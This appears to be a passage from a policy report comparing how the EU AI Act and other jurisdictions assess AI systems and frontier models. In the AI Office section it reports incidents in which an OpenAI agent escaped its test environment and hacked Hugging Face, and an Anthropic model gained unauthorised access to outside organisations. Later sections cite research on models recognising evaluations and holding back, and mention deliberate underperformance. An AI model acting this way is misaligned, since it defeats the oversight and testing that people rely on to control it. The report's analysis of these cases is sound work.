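A company that wants to become a notified body has to convince a national authority that it is independent and competent, preferably through accreditation. No law prescribes a standard for assessors under Annex VII, but European Accreditation recommends ISO/IEC 17065, which is for bodies that certify products, processes and services. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it considers these assessments product certification because the assessor reviews technical documentation as well as management procedures.

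For some product laws, the recommended standard is ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers auditors of management systems. Meeting it would not by itself show that an auditor can judge an AI system, so European Accreditation adds requirements on product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues consider this combination adequate. They have more confidence in the rules for assessors than in the choice of what assessors must examine.

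The national authority designates each body for particular types of system. A new annex lists codes for product laws, kinds of biometric system and technologies, with separate entries for text, images, structured data and generative AI. A laboratory that is good at testing facial recognition is not automatically allowed to assess a chatbot. The codes could also help with mutual recognition, because they describe an assessor's competence more precisely than the word "AI" would.

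Few bodies, if any, seem to have been designated so far. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, argued that designation could not begin until the EU and the member states had adopted further implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess all the medical AI that needs it by August 2028. Team-NB's members would have to go through designation themselves, so they have an interest in describing it as slow, but the Omnibus recitals also state that the national frameworks for conformity assessment are late.

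The Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices or lifts also assess the AI in them, provided that an authority has checked certain points about their independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the duties for products begin. It would therefore help only manufacturers who want an early assessment.

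### Harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn vague legal phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into requirements that providers and notified bodies can check. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews whether the text accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal.

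A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the requirements that the standard covers. An authority can still object, but it has to show where the system falls short. Without a standard, the provider has to make the whole case for conformity itself. The Commission can also write "common specifications" as a substitute for a standard.

Work on the standards is well behind schedule. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026. To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the formal vote if the preceding consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Under this shortcut, the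 bodies leave comments from the consultation for the next version, so a first edition could contain mistakes that reviewers had already pointed out.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the standard on quality management for the purposes of the AI Act, on 12 July 2026, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It appears to have had a formal vote, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* shows one closing in June.

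Other standards are further behind. The draft on cybersecurity went out for consultation only in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the expected publication date. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from the committee and 35 still in development. Fewer than 18 can give a presumption of conformity, because some of the published documents are technical reports, which only provide information.

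EN 18286 covers how a company works, so it can help a provider show that its procedures are sound, but not that its ranking software treats men and women alike. Until the cybersecurity standard is available, no provider of a biometric system can claim to have applied harmonised standards to every requirement. Unless the Commission supplies common specifications, all of these providers will need a notified body, and there may be none available. They have until December 2027. Some of the standards should be ready by then, but the schedule looks tight for having both the standards and the notified bodies in place.

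### A trial self-certification

A small experiment from January 2026 shows what a provider can do without finished standards. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) assessed a system that recognises emotions in faces. The system came from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam captures a visitor's face and the film changes according to whether the visitor seems angry, afraid, calm or surprised. Emotion recognition is a listed use under biometrics, so an artwork that uses it can be high-risk.

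The assessors used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It works like a long questionnaire on six topics, of which they covered two, reliability and fairness. The original software was no longer in development, so they first rebuilt it as a baseline to test and modify.

The baseline classified about 54% of the validation images correctly, which seemed passable. Further tests showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% it would have if it treated all four emotions as equally likely, so it was barely distinguishing between them. The documentation reported only accuracy and did not show this. The training images had no information on race, gender or age, so nobody could have checked the system for fairness.

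Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model, added images, and labelled them by demographic group. They also trained and tested it on altered pictures, for instance with poor lighting or simulated head coverings.

| | Baseline | Improved model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Gap between women and men | Not assessed | 3.6 points |
| Largest gap between racial groups | Not assessed | 7.9 points |
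| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not assessed | 45.6% |

They concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's criteria for both topics. Accuracy did improve, but the verdict depends heavily on the thresholds they chose, and another assessor could reasonably have failed the system on the same results. They required accuracy above 60% and accepted a gap of almost eight points between racial groups. They did not fix the poor result for older people, because they found no further training images and did not consider the elderly the main audience for the installation.

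The new model may also be overconfident, whereas the baseline was underconfident. If 78.7% is the new model's average confidence over all predictions, it is about ten points higher than the model's accuracy. A standard would have to specify whether assessors should reward high confidence or confidence that matches accuracy.

Autischer and colleagues state that their exercise does not establish legal conformity. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so passing it gives no presumption of conformity. Their assessment left out four of the catalogue's six topics, and a provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation, monitoring after sale and a declaration of conformity. They do not discuss a further obstacle under Article 43. Because emotion recognition counts as biometrics and the standards are incomplete, the provider could not certify itself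 and would have to go to a notified body.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would not have solved the problem either. This international standard, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI but sets no technical specification for individual systems. Certification bodies already audit companies against it. Even if the makers of RIOT had had exemplary procedures for assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks, the baseline model's results would still have been close to guessing. The certificate is evidence about the company, and the AI Act also requires evidence about the product. This limits its use to governments looking for foreign evidence to accept, although it appeals to them because companies in many countries can get the same one.

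## Tiers and tests for the most capable general-purpose models

The software that ranks job applicants may run on a general-purpose model, and the AI Act has separate rules for these models. It sorts them into two tiers and requires systematic risk testing only for the upper tier. Testing under these rules involves no notified body and produces no certificate, so another country could accept only test data or a test report.

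### The two tiers

The legal definition of a general-purpose model, as given on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, excludes models that a developer uses for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office looks for two signs in practice: training compute above 10^23 operations, and the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video.

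The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including its test results, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models with public parameters are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is in the upper tier.

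The upper tier is for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs there if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this above 10^25 operations of training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the upper tier unless the Commission agrees.

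These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not delay them. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as HaystackID notes.

### Estimating the training compute

A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, each parameter costs about two operations when the model makes a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It costs about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the parameters.

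The table applies the formula to three imaginary models. The last column uses the threshold in California's law on frontier developers, which is ten times the EU's.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
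| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smallest model in the table would cross it if the developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead.

The estimate covers only the main training run. Developers then train the model further, for instance by having it attempt millions of problems and rewarding successful attempts. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, compute used to improve the model before release also counts, including compute for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If this extra work used 60% as much compute as the main run, the 70-billion-parameter model would move into the upper tier.

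The formula can also give too high a figure. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should then include only those. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion for each token, its estimate would drop to 3.6 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

Neither the formula nor the threshold includes the compute spent when people use the model. A model that works for an hour can often solve problems it would get wrong in ten seconds, but its training compute is the same in both cases. A provider could therefore make a model considerably more capable after release without moving it closer to the threshold.

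### What the upper tier requires

Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The evaluations have to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This requirement is hard to meet literally, because the best laboratories may have moved on to a better protocol by the time a standards body agrees on one.

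A harmonised standard would give a presumption of conformity here too. Until there is one, providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, or they must convince the Commission by other means. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary and states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory therefore has less legal protection than a company following a harmonised standard would have.

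### From a list of risks to a release decision

A company that signs the chapter writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risk. It then takes each new model through four steps before release.

First, the company identifies the risks. It must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could come about.

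Second, it analyses each risk by testing the model, gathering outside information such as records of past incidents, and estimating the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word like "moderate".

Third, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each compulsory risk, it defines its own tiers, which must be measurable and based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also adds a safety margin to allow for problems such as the possibility that its testers may have missed some of the model's abilities.

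Fourth, if a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards or restricts the model, then repeats the steps. It may proceed only once it judges the risks acceptable.

This is close to a conformity assessment, except that the company sets the pass mark. One developer might set the threshold for its critical cyber tier at finding flaws in small programs, and another at breaking into a well-defended corporate network. Both could comply if they justified their choice, and could report that the risk was acceptable while meaning very different things. A foreign authority would learn little from these verdicts alone, though it could still use the underlying test results.

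Samwald and colleagues also allow a signatory to skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must have no new way to cause harm. If another company made the reference model, the signatory needs all the information required for a full assessment, including that model's parameters. Even within one set of rules, reusing another company's result therefore requires access that competitors will rarely give each other.

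### What makes an evaluation good enough

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have three qualities. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a computer network:

- Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test. It fails if the model saw the solutions during training, or if the developer ran the test only twice and got lucky.
- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. It fails if real networks have defenders who respond to an intrusion and the test network has none.
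- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. It fails if a second laboratory cannot find out which tools the model had.

In November 2024, while experts were still drafting the Code, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed these three qualities for EU evaluations, plus a fourth, portability. The final text does not list portability, which is unfortunate for mutual recognition because a second country can make little use of a test that only its author can run.

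The appendix also covers capability elicitation. Evaluators must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested, give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use, and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Testing teams need relevant expertise, for example a doctorate or three years of experience, and enough computing power. They may also need access to a version of the model without most of its safeguards. At least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests.

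These requirements mostly set conditions for good testing, without specifying a particular test or minimum score. That seems sensible while methods change every few months, but two laboratories could meet all the requirements and still run quite different tests.

### Outside evaluators and reports

Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is "similarly safe" or the signatory has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

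An independent evaluator must be financially and operationally independent of the developer and free to reach its own conclusions. It needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The developer chooses the evaluator, and a public authority does not have to designate it, as it would a notified body. The evaluator does not have to be based in the EU, so an American or British laboratory could do the work and have its report included in the file for the AI Office. The EU therefore already allows foreign test reports as evidence for these models, although the developer remains responsible for the conclusion.

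The developer must normally send this file, called a Model Report, to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. According to Samwald and colleagues, the report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and describes how the evaluators ran and scored each test. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides a shorter one in the meantime.

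The developer does not have to wait for approval. It updates the report when something important changes, such as new training, new tools or more compute for each answer. These updates partly make up for what the training threshold misses. For its most capable models, the developer generally sends an update at least every six months.

The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A foreign regulator would get no more than that unless it had its own arrangement with the developer or the AI Office.

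The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

After release, developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to one with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days.

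### What the AI Office can do and has done

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sorts the powers by article:

- Article 91: request documents and information.
- Article 92: evaluate a model and demand access to it.
- Article 93: order a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
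- Article 101: impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can get access to a model's source code and parameters, and may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can fine a provider for breaking the main rules, giving a misleading answer or refusing access. Before issuing an order, it usually holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments.

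Mätzler, who represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers in the upper tier got extra questions about Article 55. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 companies received requests, and most of them had not been in informal contact with the Office.

The first difficult cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI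 and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December the Office was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. The Office had not yet fined anyone or recalled a model under these rules.

Legal experts disagree on whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models escaped during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from a model's development, and that requirement would mean little if everything before release were exempt. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to apply the duty to any model that the developer later releases. A model that the developer used only internally would then fall outside the rules, even if it had broken into someone's servers.

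The Office also has limited capacity to check what companies send it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has helped by testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September. Having so few staff gives the EU a practical reason to use good test results from elsewhere, but also makes it harder to judge the quality of those results.

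### Rules in the United States and Australia

Three American states have laws for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, though they need not use any.

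Under SB 53, the Office can also designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then follow the federal rule instead. This equivalence procedure covers only federal rules on incident reporting, but a state could use the same technique for test reports from abroad.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time, but from 2028 it will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state had required this, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audit need not involve any new test of the model.

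US federal testing is voluntary. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that an executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks, which the White House completed by August. Before releasing a model, developers can submit it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" added to its name) for a 30-day review. Mills (2026) writes in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* that the review also covers biological and chemical weapons. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A foreign regulator would want to know whether that could influence the findings.

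The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and set up an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also start a month before the standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against.

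Congress could make some of this compulsory. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

Australia's proposed law, which Parliament has not passed, would require frontier companies operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models and to report incidents to the government quickly. Australian officials have argued that voluntary arrangements are not enough, citing an OpenAI agent that got into government files through an old Medicare data portal.

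| Measure | Trigger | Test or check | Assessor | Who gets the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or designation | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Developer; under the Code, usually an outside evaluator too | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Assessment of catastrophic risks | Developer | Public; state office for incidents |
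| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, above $500 million revenue | Measures in the developer's safety framework | Developer | Public; state for incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Developer and independent auditor | Public, for the framework |
| US federal tests | Developer volunteers | Cyber and other national security tests | CAISSI | US government |
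| White House Accord | Company has signed | External audit | Auditor hired by the company | Company; a board committee reviews compliance |
| Australia (proposed) | Frontier companies operating there | Independent evaluation | Independent evaluator | Government, at least for incidents |

Of these jurisdictions, only the EU has a law in force that requires model evaluations to meet a stated scientific standard. The state laws mainly require a company to publish its plans and report incidents. A developer could comply with SB 53 without having an outside test report to show the AI Office. The federal reviews should produce better technical evidence, but only for developers that volunteer and only on the risks the US government cares about.

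### Compute thresholds against capability thresholds

The EU, California and South Korea all start with compute. The case for it is mostly practical. An authority can check the developer's figure against records of the hardware used, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. Two countries can also compare their thresholds easily. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example is in the EU's upper tier but below California's threshold, so the AI Office cannot expect a Californian assessment of it.

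As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold may miss dangerous models. It can also catch too many harmless ones. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs of the drafting groups said they had written the rules for about five to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them far from the most advanced. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, to make it easier for providers to contest the presumption, and to explore thresholds based partly on capability.

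A capability threshold would account for gains from better training methods and longer thinking time, and it would exclude large models with unremarkable capabilities. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen would be in the upper tier whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^26.

But with a capability threshold, a model must be tested to find out whether the duty to test applies. A developer that tests badly, or chooses not to test, would stay in the lower tier. Models may also distort the result. Mills reports research by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic which found that advanced models can recognise an evaluation and hold back dangerous outputs. Countries would also have to agree on the test, the tools and the score, which is much harder than agreeing on a threshold number of operations.

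It is probably better to use compute to decide who must test, and capability to decide what must happen next. The EU roughly does this already, since the law sets the compute line and the Code requires tiers based on capability. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its abilities warrant it. The compute line needs regular updating, and each developer currently defines its own capability tiers. Two governments that wanted to rely on each other's results could keep different compute lines without much harm, since the only drawback would be that some models had a report from one side and not the other. They would need common capability tiers, or at least common tests, before either could rely on the other's verdict that a model is "acceptable".

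## How other countries set their tiers

Governments outside the EU have borrowed only parts of the AI Act's design. South Korea and Vietnam have laws with risk tiers, and Brazil's Senate has approved a bill that would create them. Colorado regulates automated decisions about people, while China focuses mainly on AI-generated content that reaches the public. Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom have no general legal tiers for AI.

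### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as the world's first general AI law to be fully in force. Its upper tier, "high-impact AI", covers systems that are likely to significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and that are used in one of ten listed areas. These areas include hiring, loan decisions, medical devices, drinking water and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree, according to CSET's English translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Unlike the EU's law, the Act bans no AI practices.

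The provider must check before launch whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026) presents the lawyer Lee Keun-woo's guide to this two-step test. The provider first identifies the system's area of use, which can differ from the company's industry. For example, a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is in the hiring area. The provider then considers how serious the effect is, based on how many people the system could harm, how badly and how often, and how much a human intervenes in practice.

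Lee contrasts a tool that corrects typos in CVs, which only helps the recruiter, with one that scores and ranks applicants, which effectively decides who is rejected. He doubts that a recruiter's signature takes the ranking tool out of the tier if the recruiter just copies the ranking.

The ministry's guideline is narrower. According to Park, it covers hiring only when the process is fully automated, and the ministry has said that few current uses qualify apart from highly automated self-driving cars. Ranking software is therefore probably outside the tier if a recruiter properly reviews its output, and borderline if the recruiter simply approves it.

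Companies have found this hard to apply. 조 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the government's help desk had received 461 online queries by September. Of these, 212 were about transparency, but the criteria for high-impact AI were also still causing confusion.

A provider in the upper tier needs plans for managing risks, explaining results, protecting users and supervising the system, and documents to prove that it has carried them out. It does not need an outside assessor. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, had asked the government not to require one. The Act has an article on state support for verifying and certifying AI (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), but certification is not among the duties for high-impact systems.

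The provider must also "endeavour" to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. It cannot be fined for not doing so, but public bodies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment. For a company that sells to schools or ministries, this may be a stronger incentive than the Act's fines, which are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000). The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

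The most important difference from the EU's AI Act is who the law protects. Park gives the example of a developer that makes hiring software, a start-up that resells it, a company that uses it to recruit, and a job applicant. Under the Act, the developer and the recruiting company both have duties that protect the applicant. In the Korean ministry's interpretation, the recruiting company is a "user", so the developer and the reseller have to protect the company. The applicant benefits directly only from the optional impact assessment.

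The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* included the same objection before the rules were final, that hospitals, employers and banks would not have to explain their use of AI to the people affected.

Park sits on the presidential AI council that wants the Act amended, so he is not a neutral observer. But the text of the Act supports him, because each of these duties refers to "users". He also notes that the ministry's guidelines do not bind the courts, and that they recommend considering affected people in some cases, which makes the duty less clear. In November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won still argued that the law left it unclear who had which duties, as 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

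South Korea's high-impact tier may well change. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would add AI that allocates work or manages staff to the high-impact list.

Korea has a separate tier for the most capable AI. A system belongs there if it meets three conditions:

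- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its risks could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The company must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the ministry. The threshold matches California's, so the imaginary model with 400 billion parameters would be below it. When Park wrote in spring 2026, no Korean model had reached the threshold. He cites projections for two American models, 3.8 × 10^26 operations for GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. The first companies in this tier are likely to have done their testing abroad, so Korea has a practical interest in foreign test results.

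### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation. Among other provisions, legislators dropped the duty to carry out impact assessments.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The technology's output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

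The law excludes spam filters and spell-checkers. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. A chatbot company can therefore limit its responsibility through its terms of use, much as it can in the EU. Medical devices supervised by the US Food and Drug Administration are exempt too, so the law does not apply to the insulin pump's dosing component, which is high-risk in the EU.

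Most of the duties are to disclose information. The developer of ranking software must tell employers what the software is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and what its known limitations are. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the software. An employer that rejects an applicant has 30 days to explain what role the software played. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable.

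Nobody has to test the software for bias before selling it. The attorney general enforces the law afterwards, and normally gives a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Other countries will not have much official checking to rely on. Developers still have a reason to test, because complying with the law is no defence against a discrimination claim.

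The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. The Colorado Attorney General's office has to adopt them before the law takes effect, according to the timetable on its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The August draft would make the human reviewer more independent, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

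### China

China regulates specific kinds of AI services. Park lists rules for recommendation algorithms (2022), deepfakes (2023), generative AI (2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (2025). Scholars proposed a general AI law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

China regulates generative AI according to its influence on the public. Its 2023 rules apply to services offered to people in mainland China and exclude tools that a company uses only internally. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This requirement mainly affects public chatbots and similar services.

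The Chinese test has a numerical pass mark, which the AI Act lacks. In 2024, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a technical document on how to assess a generative AI service. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including content that undermines the state, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, and draw at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

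These figures are hard to compare because each provider can write its own questions. A score of 92% on one company's question bank may be less impressive than 90% on another's. With 1,000 questions and a true rate of 90%, the measured rate will also typically vary by chance by about two percentage points in either direction.

The provider can run the assessment itself or hire a laboratory. State authorities then review the results, and can test the service themselves, before deciding whether to accept the filing.

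### Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam's AI law is probably the closest of these to the EU's. Parliament passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It classifies systems as high, medium or low risk. Providers classify their own systems and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any that are high or medium risk. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment. The provider can usually do this itself, but the government can list systems that need a certificate from a recognised assessment body. Vietnam could therefore have certificates for other countries to recognise, as well as bodies that could assess systems against foreign requirements.

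Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, has passed the Senate and, according to Park, was still under review in the Chamber of Deputies in spring 2026. The Senate's version treats recruitment as high-risk and requires the system's developer or user to assess the algorithm's impact. None of this is binding until the bill becomes law, and the Chamber can still change the categories.

### Countries without legal tiers

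Japan's AI law of 2025 promotes research and use, and Park describes it as soft law. The government issues guidance and encourages cooperation without imposing penalties. The law does not list high-risk systems or require an assessment before sale.

The United Kingdom set out its approach in a 2023 white paper, which Park quotes: "We will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies." Existing regulators apply existing laws in their own fields. Data protection and equality law cover hiring software, while medical device rules cover the software in an insulin pump. The sector therefore determines whether there is a test result to recognise.

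Singapore's national AI strategy favours rules that vary with the risk of each use. As Park notes, it contrasts AI that improves a video game with AI that helps managers choose job candidates. But Singapore has not turned this into a general law with tiers. Instead, in 2022 the government launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with free software. A company uses the software to measure, for example, whether a model treats groups differently or fails when the data change slightly. The company also answers questions about its own procedures. The framework covers 11 principles, including fairness, robustness and human oversight.

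AI Verify sets no ethical pass mark. Its report on ranking software, for example, would give figures for each group but no official verdict on whether they are good enough. The report therefore can't serve as a certificate, but it is still fairly useful to a foreign regulator, who can apply their own threshold to the figures.

### The same hiring software in five places

Suppose a company sells ranking software to employers, and a recruiter reads the ranking before deciding whom to interview.

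| Place | Tier | Evidence required | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Technical documentation, test results, declaration of conformity | Provider; authorities can check later |
| South Korea | Probably not high-impact if the recruiter's review is genuine | If high-impact: plans for risk, explanation, user protection and supervision | Provider; the ministry confirms the tier on request |
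| China | No special tier for hiring | Impact assessment under data protection law | Employer; authorities can inspect |
| Singapore | None | Nothing specific to AI; an AI Verify report is optional | The company or a tester it hires |
| Colorado | Covered, from January 2027 | Documentation for the employer, notices to applicants, records | Developer and employer; attorney general later |

The Chinese entry comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires a company that uses personal data for automated decisions to assess the impact beforehand and keep the report for three years. If a recruitment site let the public upload CVs to a chatbot for a rating, the generative AI rules could apply as well. The chatbot might then have to pass the 1,000-question test, in which very few questions have to be about fair hiring.

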